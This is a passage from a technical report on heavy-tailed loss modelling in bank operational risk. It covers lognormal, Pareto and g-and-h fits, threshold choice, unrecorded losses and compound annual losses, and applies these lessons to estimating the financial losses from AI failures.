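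A different estimator, which also allows for thin tails, could not rule out a thin tail at any of the six banks. The researchers therefore fitted the lognormal again, using only the largest losses and varying the number from the top 10 to the top 200. At four banks, the estimates of its median and σ became stable and plausible once enough of the smaller losses were dropped. At one of these four, the estimates were stable and plausible for the top 30 to 70 losses but implausible for more than 100. At the other two banks, the estimates became unstable when few losses remained.

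Once both tails were plausible, they simulated a million years of losses for each bank. They also drew losses at random from each bank's records, a method that can never produce a loss larger than the largest on record. The table gives the median bank's annual loss as a percentage of its assets.

| Source of the largest losses | 95 percent | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.468 |
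| Lognormal tail | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| The bank's own records | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.058 |

The Pareto loss estimate was 1.4 times the lognormal estimate at the 95 percent quantile, 2.1 times at 99 percent and 6.7 times at 99.9 percent. The Pareto estimate was close to the operational risk capital that the Basel Committee expected banks to hold, about 0.6 percent of assets, while the lognormal estimate was far too low.

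That comparison is weaker than it looks because the 0.6 percent came from the capital that banks already held, and nobody had observed a thousand years of losses. The gap between the curves also depended on the model for the number of losses. In simulations that predicted each bank's yearly number of losses from its size instead of using the bank's own count, the factor at the 99.9 percent quantile was 3.0 with the Poisson and 1.5 with the negative binomial, which lets the count vary more widely. With the negative binomial, some simulated years had so many ordinary losses that the total was very large, so the tail of the single-loss distribution mattered less.

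In a comment printed with their paper, Kuritzkes showed that a lognormal closely matched five years of losses at another large bank. Kuritzkes was still persuaded that the tail was Pareto, but doubted that any single bank could measure it. If six banks each had 20 losses a year above $1 million and differed only in having one each of the six values of ξ, their capital estimates would run from $208 million to $4.3 billion. The range is this wide because the formula raises 20,000, the number of such losses in a thousand years, to the power of ξ, which gives about 140 for the lowest ξ and about 4,900 for the highest. With a single year of data, it was impossible to tell whether the banks really differed in risk by a factor of 20 or the estimates were noisy.

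### Seven banks with at least 1,000 losses

The strongest case against the Pareto came from *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper. Dutta and Perry used a 2004 survey of 23 institutions and kept the seven with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more; the median institution among the other 16 had reported fewer than 200. They fitted a range of curves to each bank's losses and simulated a million years from each fit. They required a curve to fit the losses and give a realistic capital estimate, which they defined as less than 3 percent of the bank's assets.

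A Pareto tail usually passed the statistical tests but gave realistic capital estimates for only two of the seven banks, and the estimates varied widely with the loss threshold where the tail began. When the tail was fitted to the largest 5 percent of losses, the capital estimate for three banks exceeded the bank's total assets. The lognormal, adjusted for the missing losses below $10,000, gave unrealistic estimates for three of the seven.

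The curve they preferred was the g-and-h distribution, which starts with a draw Z from the standard bell curve and turns it into a loss:

loss = A + B × (e^(gZ) − 1) / g × e^(hZ²/2)

When h is 0, the g-and-h distribution is a lognormal shifted by a constant, with g as its σ. A positive h makes the tail heavier, so that far out it behaves like a power law with an α of 1/h. The distribution fitted all seven banks well and gave realistic capital estimates for each, with a median of 0.79 percent of assets. Drawing at random from the banks' own records gave 0.27 percent.

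The simpler curves did much better on single business lines, where the losses are more alike. The table, from Dutta and Perry's *An Appendix to A Tale of Tails*, gives median capital as a percentage of the bank's total assets. Each median covers three to six banks.

| Business line | g-and-h | Lognormal | Loglogistic | Pareto tail, largest 5 percent | Own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and sales | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 2.46 | 0.01 |
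| Retail banking | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 13.76 | 0.05 |
| Commercial banking | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.73 | too few losses | 0.01 |
| Agency services | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The loglogistic looks much like a lognormal but has a power-law tail. Across these four lines, the lognormal passed a goodness-of-fit test 21 times, and in 19 of those cases it gave capital below 3 percent of assets. The same was true in 16 of the 20 cases where the loglogistic passed and 6 of the 10 where the Pareto tail passed. A bank that modelled each line separately with a lognormal would therefore usually have got a believable answer, though one of the two remaining lognormal cases gave capital of between 20 and 100 percent of the bank's assets.

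De Fontnouvelle and colleagues had found the lognormal's estimates far too low, but here they are as high as the g-and-h's or higher in two of the four lines. The difference is probably due to how each team fitted the lognormal. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues simulated one fitted only to the largest losses, with a moderate σ. Dutta and Perry fitted theirs to every loss above $10,000, the kind of fit that had implied average losses of less than a dollar. This kind of fit can produce a huge σ, which gives the lognormal a tail as heavy as those of many power laws.

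Their standard for realistic capital is somewhat suspect because it sets a maximum but no minimum, so a curve can fail for having too heavy a tail but never for having too thin a one. They acknowledge that the 3 percent maximum was arbitrary and that some estimates below it may be unreasonably low. They also judged the g-and-h by eye, on plots of predicted against actual losses, while the other curves had to pass formal tests.

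Their better argument is that extreme value methods can overstate the tail. They cite a simulation study in which the losses were lognormal, but the methods gave too heavy a tail even in reasonably large samples. They expect these methods to inflate capital estimates for any bank with fewer than 100,000 losses.

### How slowly the g-and-h approaches a power law

Degen and colleagues then worked out why the two approaches disagreed. At the level of the whole bank, Dutta and Perry's estimates of g lay between 1.79 and 2.30, and their estimates of h between 0.10 and 0.35. With an h of 0.2, the curve ends up as a power law with an α of 5, which is a thin tail by the standards of operational risk. But it gets there extraordinarily slowly. Its local tail index is

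local tail index = φ(z) / ( (1 − Φ(z)) × (g / (1 − e^(−gz)) + hz) )

if A is 0. For a g of 2 and an h of 0.2, this gives 0.86 at the 95 percent quantile, 1.3 at 99.9 percent and 1.7 for a loss with a chance of one in a million. The index reaches 3 only at a loss with a chance of about 1 in 10^49.

An extreme value method that assumes a constant α will therefore badly misestimate the tail of a g-and-h distribution. Degen and colleagues simulated a million losses from this distribution, more than 20 times as many as Moscadelli had, and plotted the Hill estimate for many thresholds. The plot was flat at a ξ of about 0.7, which could easily be taken as reliable, but the true value was 0.2. With a g of 4, the plot settled at about 1.2, which implies an infinite average loss when the true average is finite. In samples of 2,000 losses, with a g of 2 and an h of 0.2, the typical error was nearly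 four times the true value.

Suppose this g-and-h curve is the true loss distribution and two analysts know its 95 percent quantile exactly. One fits a power law to the largest 5 percent of a very large sample and gets an α of 0.98. The other models losses above that quantile with a lognormal whose σ is 2, the same as g.

| Analyst's curve | One loss in 1,000 | One loss in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
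| Power law, α = 0.98 | 1.5 times too high | 12 times too high |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2.1 times too low | 6.6 times too low |

The lognormal and the power law both have tolerable errors for the worst loss in a thousand. For the losses that determined a bank's capital, the power law's error is larger than the lognormal's and in the opposite direction.

Degen and colleagues had no operational loss data of their own, and their result holds only if bank losses follow a g-and-h curve, which they did not claim. They did fit both a Pareto tail and a g-and-h curve to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims. The two estimates differed by less than 1 percent at the 99 percent quantile and by 19 percent at 99.9 percent, where the Pareto was higher. The 99.9 percent quantile of the claims themselves was higher than either estimate, but it depends on only the two or three largest claims.

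Both sides usually found the tail heavier than a lognormal's, so they mostly disagree about how fast it bends. Dutta and Perry fitted a g-and-h distribution with a constant h in 30 cases, each covering one bank's losses in one business line. In 24 cases h was positive, which means a heavier tail than a lognormal's, and in the other six it was negative, which means a thinner one.

### What carries over to AI losses

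A good fit to ordinary losses was little evidence of a good fit in the tail. In simulations by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues, the lognormal came within 9 percent of the banks' own records at the 99 percent quantile of annual loss, whichever model they used for the number of losses. A Pareto tail was as defensible as the lognormal but gave up to 6.7 times as much capital at the 99.9 percent quantile. Likewise, an analyst who finds that an expert's interval matches a few years of AI failures has tested only the middle of the distribution.

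The lognormal erred in both directions, but it is much less likely to err on the high side when fitted to an expert's interval. Banks got absurdly high figures from it when a few huge losses inflated σ. An interval fixes σ in advance, and the example's σ of 1.40 is lower than the g of any of Dutta and Perry's seven banks. Matching the lowest g, 1.79, would take an interval whose top is about 360 times its bottom. The banks' figures mix many kinds of loss, so one kind of AI failure might well vary less, but a lognormal from a typical interval is still more likely to be too low than too high.

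Analysts who replace the lognormal with a power law risk overstating the tail. For banks, the usual methods gave an α near 1, but correcting for small samples raised it to between 1.16 and 2.0. The central value of 1 for AI rests mainly on cyber estimates of 0.90 and 0.97, which came from 87 and 67 losses. If the tail of cyber losses also gets thinner at the largest losses, the right α for very large AI losses is closer to the top of the range of 0.7 to 1.5.

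Banks could also reject any capital estimate larger than the bank itself, because a bank can lose only what it is worth. AI analysts lack that check. Cirillo and Taleb apply their ceiling to the bank's own losses and leave out losses that spread to others, which could be most of the damage in a serious AI failure. Bank records may also have missed the worst cases. In the discussion of the paper by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues, the economist Darrell Duffie pointed out that only firms that survive contribute to a loss database. A record of AI losses that relied on companies to report their own would have the same gap.

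## Choosing where the tail begins

The Pareto estimates for banks depended on the loss size at which the tail began, and the running example has simply put that point at $100 million. Analysts who have loss records usually work with a method called peaks over threshold, which has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Subtract u from every loss above it to get the excesses, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them.
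3. Use the fitted curve to estimate losses larger than any on record.

Under the generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than x is

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx / β)^(−1/ξ)

where β (beta) sets the scale of the excesses and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is positive, the curve eventually falls like a power law with an α of 1/ξ. When ξ is 0 it is an exponential curve, and when ξ is negative there is a largest possible loss.

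The method relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2011), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, count among the most prominent results of extreme value theory. For almost any common loss distribution, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution increasingly closely as the threshold rises. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary losses. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how high the threshold must be in practice.

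If s is the share of all losses above u, the quantile formula, as given by Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, is

quantile = u + (β / ξ) × ( (s / (1 − p))^ξ − 1 )

When β equals ξ × u, this reduces to u × (s / (1 − p))^ξ, the formula used earlier for a power-law tail. In the running example, u is $100 million and s is 5 percent, so the 99.9 percent quantile is $100 million × 50^ξ. That is $1.5 billion when ξ is 0.7, $5 billion when ξ is 1.0 and $16 billion when ξ is 1.3. Each increase of 0.3 in ξ multiplies the quantile by 3.2, and moving the threshold can easily change the estimated ξ by that much.

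### Low and high thresholds

A low threshold includes many ordinary losses, so the fit describes those instead of the tail, while a high threshold leaves few losses to fit. Suppose losses follow the example's lognormal, and an analyst with a very large sample estimates ξ with the Hill estimator and extrapolates along a power law.

| Threshold | Losses above it, out of every 1,000 | Estimated ξ | Estimated 99.9 percent quantile | Estimate ÷ true value |
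|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 500 | 1.12 | $10.3 billion | 14 |
| $32 million | 200 | 0.78 | $2.0 billion | 2.7 |
| $60 million | 100 | 0.66 | $1.3 billion | 1.7 |
| $100 million | 50 | 0.58 | $986 million | 1.3 |
| $260 million | 10 | 0.47 | $774 million | 1.0 |

The true ξ of a lognormal is 0, and none of these estimates is close to it. The estimate at the $260 million threshold still gives the right quantile because it extrapolates only a short way. But an analyst with 1,000 losses would have ten above that threshold, so the standard error of ξ would be about a third of the estimate, compared with about 4 percent at the lowest threshold.

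A low threshold can also make the estimate too low. If losses above $100 million follow a power law with an α of 0.7, a threshold of $10 million gives a ξ of 1.20 instead of 1.43, and a 99.9 percent quantile of $17 billion instead of $27 billion.

The number of losses needed depends on how heavy the tail is. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, put the minimum for fitting the curve at around 20 losses in the tail, whatever the size of the whole sample. Estimating quantiles accurately takes more. Embrechts and colleagues summarise simulations by McNeil and Saladin, who drew losses from known curves and checked when the method recovered the true quantiles. The table gives the total number of losses needed.

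| True curve | Threshold | For the 99 percent quantile | For the 99.9 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 70 percent quantile | 167 | 333 |
| Lognormal | 90 percent quantile | 250 | 250 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 70 percent quantile | 333 | 667 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 90 percent quantile | 250 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 70 percent quantile | more than 667 | more than 667 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 90 percent quantile | 1,000 | 2,000 |

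Embrechts and colleagues describe these figures as a best case, because the simulated losses were independent and all came from the same distribution. They also say their standard of accuracy was somewhat arbitrary. Even so, at 20 serious AI failures a year, collecting 2,000 losses would take a century.

### Ways to choose a threshold

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. Many of the graphical ones rely on the fact that if losses above one threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, losses above every higher threshold do too, with the same ξ. An analyst can therefore look for the threshold above which the estimates of ξ stop changing.

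A Hill plot shows the estimated ξ for different numbers of tail losses, and the analyst looks for a flat stretch. The plot may have several flat stretches, or the flat stretch may be in the wrong place, as it was in the simulation by Degen and colleagues.

A mean excess plot shows the average excess above each possible threshold. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the points lie on a straight line with slope ξ / (1 − ξ). The plot doesn't work if ξ is 1 or more, because the average excess is then infinite. Dutta and Perry had this problem with more than half of their seven banks. They found that such plots could justify several thresholds for the same bank, some leading to low capital estimates and others to high ones.

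An analyst can choose the threshold with a bootstrap instead of by eye. The bootstrap draws many artificial samples from the recorded losses and finds the threshold with the smallest combined error from bias and chance. Dutta and Perry used 10,000 such samples for each bank. The best threshold included every loss for some banks and hardly any for others, and the resulting capital estimates were unreasonably high.

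Another approach is to pick the threshold above which the curve fits best. Dutta and Perry found that formal tests accepted the generalized Pareto distribution at almost every threshold that left up to 1,000 losses above it, so the tests couldn't show which of those thresholds was better.

A threshold that gives a good fit can also give an absurd estimate. Chen and Cosslett (2021), in *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events*, used best-fit thresholds for three types of loss at an international bank and estimated ξ at 1.59, 1.12 and 0.71. The 1.59 came from 43 losses in a category that includes regulatory fines, and the fitted curve comfortably passed three tests of fit. It implied that one year in a thousand would bring losses more than 300 times what the bank had lost in that category over about nine years.

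The simplest rule is to use a fixed share of the losses, such as the largest 5 percent. Dutta and Perry fell back on this rule because they could apply it to every bank in the same way. It is hard to manipulate, but it has no connection to where the tail begins. Belzile and Davison reject it on theoretical grounds, because the share of losses above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows. With a fixed share, extra data reduce the random error but leave the bias unchanged.

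### Moving the threshold

Dutta and Perry found that capital estimates were highly sensitive to the threshold. For each bank, they set the threshold so that 10 losses lay above it, fitted the curve and simulated the capital estimate. They repeated this with 20 losses, 30 losses and so on up to 1,000.

They plotted ξ against the number of tail losses for six of the seven banks. Three of the six had reasonable capital estimates at some thresholds. At the other three, ξ stayed above 1 at nearly every threshold, and no threshold would have produced a believable estimate.

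The capital estimates moved so much because they depend exponentially on ξ. For a power-law tail, Dutta and Perry give the approximation

capital = u × (1000 × N)^ξ

where N is the number of losses above u, counted here per year. If N is 50, an increase of only 0.1 in ξ multiplies the capital estimate by 50,000^0.1, or nearly 3.

The threshold matters less when the analyst does not extrapolate far. Chen and Cosslett simulated 3,000 losses from a mixture of three curves and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution above three thresholds. Their published quantiles describe only the losses above each threshold, so the same quantile refers to a different level of rarity at each one. The table uses their fitted curves to compare the same quantiles of all losses across the three thresholds.

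| Threshold | Losses above it | ξ | Loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Loss that about 1 in 42,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 1.04 | 1,830 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 118 | 1.18 | 2,110 | 171,000 |
| 10 | 258 | 1.09 | 1,860 | 110,000 |

The estimates for the worst loss in 1,000 differ by at most 15 percent, while those for the far rarer loss differ by a factor of 1.9. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) reports the same pattern in simulations where the true threshold was known. Several automatic methods had similar errors when estimating a quantile within the range of the data. For quantiles 10 or 100 times rarer, all the errors grew and differed more between methods.

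The estimated quantile can stay stable even when ξ does not, because β can shift to compensate. Belzile and Davison show this with 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua between 1878 and 2016. As they moved the threshold, the estimated ξ varied a good deal, but the estimate of the worst rainfall in a century hardly changed. The estimate based on the Hill estimator, which has no separate β, rose steadily as they included more days. An analyst should therefore check how the quantile changes with the threshold. However, rainfall has a much thinner tail than bank losses, and Dutta and Perry's capital estimates were not stable in this way.

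### Estimates from 20 tail losses

Even with the right threshold, a quantile estimated from few tail losses is very uncertain. Suppose 20 recorded AI failures have cost more than $100 million and the estimated α is 1. Recording that many would take about 20 years if there were 20 serious failures a year and one in 20 cost that much. The standard error of α is α / √20, or 0.22, so its 95 percent range runs from 0.56 to 1.44.

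At the upper end of that range, the 99.9 percent quantile is 50^(1/1.44), or about 15 times the threshold. At the lower end, it is 50^(1/0.56), or more than 1,000 times the threshold. The same 20 losses are therefore consistent with a quantile of $1.5 billion and with one of over $100 billion. These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for so few losses. An exact calculation for a power law gives about 14 to 600 times the threshold, which is narrower but hardly more useful.

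These ranges assume that the tail follows an exact power law above the threshold. An analyst who also estimates β has to fit two parameters to the same 20 losses. According to Belzile and Davison, the standard error of ξ in large samples is then (1 + ξ) / √n, compared with ξ / √n for the Hill estimator. If ξ is 1, the standard error doubles to 0.45, and the 95 percent range runs from about 0.1, where the tail is close to exponential, to 1.9, well above the value of 1 at which the average loss becomes infinite.

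Both formulas also treat the threshold as known, so the real range is wider than any of these ranges. Clauset and colleagues derive their formula on that assumption, and Belzile and Davison complain that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in the threshold once they have chosen one.

### Losses that go unrecorded

A record of losses usually also has a reporting threshold, below which nobody records a loss. This threshold is separate from the point where the tail begins. Horbenko and colleagues mention thresholds of €10,000 for a bank's internal records, €20,000 for a database shared by a group of banks, and $1 million for a commercial database of publicly known losses. An analyst who ignores the unrecorded losses will fit the wrong curve to the recorded ones.

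Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, measured the effect on the 99.9 percent quantile of annual loss. They assumed lognormal losses and a Poisson number of losses per year, and compared three ways of fitting the records:

- The correct model fits the part of a lognormal that lies above the reporting threshold, and then works out how many losses are missing.
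- The "naive" model fits an ordinary lognormal to the recorded losses as if they were complete.
- The "shifted" model fits a lognormal that starts at the reporting threshold instead of at zero.

The naive model underestimated the quantile in every practical case. Leaving out the small losses makes the rest look more alike, so the fitted σ is always too small, and the model also undercounts the losses. The estimate was up to about 35 percent too low with a true σ of 1, and more than 50 percent too low with a σ of 2 and at least 10 recorded losses a year. The shifted model usually overestimated the quantile, by up to 100 percent for a σ of 1 but mostly by less than 10 percent for a σ of 2.

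Their formulas also apply to the running example. If only failures above $10 million are recorded, half of all failures are missing. The naive model then gives a median of $31 million and a σ of 0.84 instead of the true 1.40. Its 99.9 percent quantile for a single failure is $415 million instead of the true $756 million.

The correct model gives less certain estimates. Luo and colleagues simulated four years of losses from a known distribution, with 62 losses above the reporting threshold and about a tenth of all losses missing. They calculated the 99.9 percent quantile of annual loss from the best-fitting parameter values alone, then with an allowance for error in those values.

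| Model | Best-fitting values only | Allowing for error in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18,000 | 51,000 |
| Shifted | 22,000 | 32,000 |
| Naive | 8,400 | 12,000 |

The curve that generated the losses has a true quantile of roughly 50,000, by the standard approximation from the largest single loss. All three models, including the correct one, were therefore far too low before the allowance for error. The correct model came close to the true value after the allowance partly by luck, since this was a single simulated sample. The shifted model looked cautious before the allowance but was too low after it.

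### Thresholds for AI losses

Lists of AI incidents mostly record what reaches the news, so their reporting threshold cannot be stated in dollars. A chatbot's embarrassing mistake may be widely reported although it cost very little, while a company may settle a $10 million loss in private. The correct model of Luo and colleagues needs a known cutoff, so it cannot account for the losses missing from such a list.

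A partial solution is to set the tail threshold high enough that any loss above it would almost certainly become public, perhaps at $100 million or more. Missing small failures then do not affect ξ, but they still inflate s, the share of failures above the threshold. If 5 percent of all failures exceed $100 million, and half of all failures go unrecorded, all of them small, then 10 percent of recorded failures exceed $100 million. An analyst who multiplied that 10 percent by an expert's estimate of all failures in a year would count twice as many large losses as there are. Counting losses above $100 million per year directly is safer because it requires no information about small failures.

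An elicited interval provides no observed losses above the threshold, and the 95 percent quantile becomes the threshold by default. This is the fixed-share rule, with the share set by the custom of asking for 90 percent intervals. If the analyst had asked the same expert for an 80 percent interval, its upper end would have been $60 million, and the tail would have started there. The table shows how much the starting point matters when the tail has an α of 1 and losses below the threshold follow the example's lognormal.

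| Tail begins at | Share of failures above it | 99.9 percent quantile | 99.99 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 10 percent | $6.0 billion | $60 billion |
| $100 million | 5 percent | $5.0 billion | $50 billion |
| $260 million | 1 percent | $2.6 billion | $26 billion |
| $1 billion | 0.05 percent | $756 million | $5.0 billion |
| No power-law tail | | $756 million | $1.8 billion |

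Choosing an 80 percent interval instead of a 90 percent one changes the quantiles by only a fifth, much less than a plausible error in ξ would. The larger risk is that the power law starts well beyond any loss the expert had in mind. If it starts at $1 billion, the plain lognormal gives the correct 99.9 percent quantile, and attaching a tail at $100 million overstates that quantile by a factor of 6.6.

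## Annual losses and capital that depend on a few rare events

Insurers, and companies that set money aside against failures, need to estimate losses over a whole year. The lognormal's error is larger for a year's losses than for a single loss. In the running example, if losses above $100 million follow a power law with an α of 1, the lognormal's figure for the worst failure in a thousand is 6.6 times too low. With ten serious failures a year, its figure for the worst year in a thousand is about 24 times too low.

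### The single-loss approximation

A year's total loss S is a compound sum, in which both the number of terms and their sizes are random:

S = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_N

N is the number of failures in the year, with an average of λ (lambda), and each X is the cost of one failure. Banks usually estimated the quantiles of S by simulation, but Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, derived a formula that doesn't require it.

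The formula relies on a property that the lognormal and the Pareto share. When the sum of several such losses is extremely large, the cause is almost always one huge loss, not many fairly large ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds a very large amount x is therefore close to the chance that a single failure does, multiplied by the average number of failures:

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

Setting the left side to 1 − p gives the single-loss approximation:

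annual quantile at p ≈ severity quantile at 1 − (1 − p) / λ

With ten failures a year, the 99.9 percent quantile of the annual total is close to the 99.99 percent quantile of a single failure. The table adds an allowance for the year's other failures.

| Curve for one failure | 99.99 percent quantile of one failure | Allowance for the other failures | Worst year in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $1.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
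| Power-law tail, α = 1.5 | $6.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Power-law tail, α = 1 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $50.5 billion |

The error grows sharply with the number of failures. If serious failures happen only once in ten years, the annual 99.9 percent quantile corresponds to the 99 percent quantile of a single failure, and the lognormal understates it by a factor of 1.9 when α is 1. With 100 failures a year, the lognormal understates the annual quantile by a factor of more than 70. The choice of curve therefore matters more if AI failures become more common.

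### Correcting the approximation

The allowance in the table comes from later refinements. Böcker and Sprittulla, in *Operational VAR*, added a correction of (λ − 1) times the mean for losses with a finite mean. A later version by Degen uses λ times the mean, as the table does. When α is exactly 1 and the mean is infinite, Degen's version uses the average that losses would have if each were capped at the severity quantile.

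The correction matters most when losses are frequent and the tail is thin. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) tests the uncorrected formula on lognormal losses and finds it very poor when σ is 1. With 100 such losses a year and a median loss of 1, the formula puts the 99.9 percent quantile of the annual total at about 71, less than half the average of 165.

The correction can also distort the estimate when α is slightly above 1, because the mean is then finite but very large. At α = 1.001, the running example has a mean loss of about $5 billion, so ten failures add $50 billion and double the estimate. At α = 1, the correction is only $0.5 billion. Opdyke (2016), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, identifies this jump and removes it by interpolation. Analysts whose α is near 1, the central value for AI, should check for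 it.

Böcker and Klüppelberg conclude that the number of losses affects the far tail only through its average, not through the spread around it. This can fail at the 99.9 percent quantile, where a more variable count changed the estimates in bank simulations by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues. The formula also assumes that the number of losses is independent of their size. Opdyke notes that specialists widely regard this as unrealistic and that the effect on capital can be very large. In AI, a single fault in a widely used model could make failures both more numerous and more expensive.

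Böcker and Klüppelberg also suggest asking experts for the most likely size of the largest single loss in the coming year. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, multiplying that figure by a factor that depends only on α gives the annual loss quantile. For the 99.9 percent quantile, the factor is 524 when α is 1.2, 2,000 when α is 1 and 15,496 when α is 0.8, so an answer of $25 million would become $13 billion, $50 billion or $390 billion. Experts can answer this more easily than a question about a thousand-year loss, but their answer affects the result much less than the analyst's α.

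### When the average loss is infinite

Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova (2006) warned banks in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* that infinite-mean models, those with an α of 1 or less, cause problems for the loss distribution approach.

A single loss dominates the total even in ordinary years. If α is 0.7, a long series of losses adds up on average to only about 3.3 times its largest loss, however many losses it contains. With a lognormal, the largest loss's share of the total shrinks as losses accumulate.

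Expected shortfall is the average loss in the years worse than a given quantile. Regulators and insurers often prefer it to the quantile because it reflects how bad those years are. For the running example's worst year in a thousand, the expected shortfall is roughly 1.5 times the quantile under the lognormal, 3 times when α is 1.5, and 11 times when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, it is infinite. A simulation will still produce a finite number, but it is meaningless and tends to grow as more years are simulated.

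The third is that pooling risks, the basis of insurance, can make matters worse. Suppose two companies each face one loss from a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million and has an α of 1. Each has a 10 percent chance of losing more than $10 million. If they split both losses equally, each bears half of the other's loss as well as half of its own, and its chance of losing more than $10 million rises to 11.5 percent.

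Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every amount above the minimum loss when independent Pareto losses have an α of 1 or less. Anyone who prefers smaller losses is then better off holding one whole loss than sharing. The table uses the running example's curves to apply the single-loss approximation to ten companies that each average one serious failure a year.

| Curve for one failure | Ten companies' separate 99.9 percent quantiles, added up | 99.9 percent quantile of the pool |
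|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $7.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Power-law tail, α = 1.5 | $14 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Power-law tail, α = 1 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Power-law tail, α = 0.7 | $267 billion | $717 billion |

Under the lognormal, pooling reduces the capital required by three-quarters. It makes no difference when α is 1, and it nearly triples the requirement when α is 0.7.

Every real loss has a limit, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* argues that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that the results of truncating them depend on the method. Chen and colleagues also show that capping each loss doesn't restore the benefit of pooling if the cap is high enough. With ten equal shares, pooling still raises every quantile up to the one at which a single loss reaches a tenth of the cap. The danger therefore depends on whether α stays at or below 1 over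 the range of losses that matters to the insurer, and the estimates for cyber losses don't settle this.

### A few losses and most of the money

Bank records show how concentrated losses can be. The table covers the three types of loss that Chen and Cosslett studied at an international bank, with each type's losses rescaled to average 0.1.

| Type of loss | Losses recorded | Losses above the threshold | Their share of the total | Share of the largest single loss |
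|---|---|---|---|---|
| External fraud | 423 | 100 | 96 percent | 73 percent |
| Clients, products and business practices | 324 | 43 | 99 percent | 53 percent |
| Execution and process management | 746 | 93 | 73 percent | 7 percent |

The largest external fraud loss came from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and was 37 times the second largest. An analyst who studied the bank without that loss would have had a very different picture of fraud. The largest loss from business practices was a fine over money laundering.

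The choice of curve mattered more when losses were more concentrated. Chen and Cosslett fitted a generalized Pareto distribution and a lognormal to the losses above each threshold and calculated the 99.9 percent quantile of those losses. For business practices, the Pareto gave 1,014 and the lognormal 36, a factor of 28. The factor was 5.5 for external fraud and 1.6 for process management. The two curves fitted about equally well in all three cases. Even with the same type of curve, the estimate can depend heavily on a few losses. In a study Chen and Cosslett cite, removing the three largest losses lowered the 99.9 percent quantile by 65 percent.

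del Castillo, Daoudi and Serra (2012), in *The Full-Tails Gamma Distribution Applied to Model Extreme Values*, give a more extreme case. They took a sample of 40 large fraud losses in corporate finance, rescaled so that the losses exceeded the threshold by 100 on average. They fitted a Pareto, which had an α of 0.45, and a curve that behaves like a power law at first and then falls exponentially. On a graph the two look much alike over the recorded losses. The chance of a loss larger than any on record was 5.5 percent under the Pareto and 2.7 percent under the other curve.

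They then simulated years with 20 such losses on average. The capital estimate was 10,820 with the exponential cutoff and 5.78 billion with the Pareto. The single-loss approximation gives 5.5 billion for the Pareto, so simulation error does not explain the gap. If the unit were $1,000, the bank would have to hold nearly $6 trillion under the Pareto.

Few people would accept $6 trillion, but that doesn't make 10,820 right. A statistical test favoured the cutoff only narrowly (p = 0.042), and 40 losses give little information about where a cutoff lies. When del Castillo and colleagues redrew the 40 losses at random, ten of the resulting samples gave capital of between 3,300 and 16,900 with the cutoff, and between 1.7 million and 25 trillion with the Pareto. They count the greater stability of the cutoff's estimates in its favour. But a curve that falls exponentially will give stable estimates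 even if the real tail doesn't fall that way, so the estimates can be stable and still far too low.

### Uncertainty that pushes estimates up

Estimates of bank capital can overstate the tail, which counts against the claim that analysts understate it. In *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014), Opdyke simulated 1,000 sets of losses from a known curve whose true capital requirement was $391 million. Fitting the correct type of curve to each set gave an average estimate of $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. The method overstated capital by more than 60 percent on average, even though the data had no flaws.

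The cause is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. A far quantile rises faster and faster as σ increases, so overestimating σ raises the quantile more than underestimating σ by the same amount lowers it. If the true σ is the example's 1.40 and analysts estimate 1.2 half of the time and 1.6 the other half, their 99.99 percent quantiles for a single failure are $0.9 billion and $3.8 billion. The average is $2.4 billion, 29 percent above the true $1.8 billion.

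The bias is worse with a power law. If the true ξ is 1 and the estimates are equally often 0.8 and 1.2, the average estimate in the running example is $94 billion, while the true figure is $50 billion. Opdyke found an overstatement of more than 80 percent in simulations with a ξ of 1.1. The bias from estimating the number of losses was slightly negative and rarely exceeded 1 percent. Opdyke was the head of operational risk modelling at GE Capital, a company subject to these capital rules, and the paper proposes a method that lowers the requirement. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and other studies of banks found the same upward bias.

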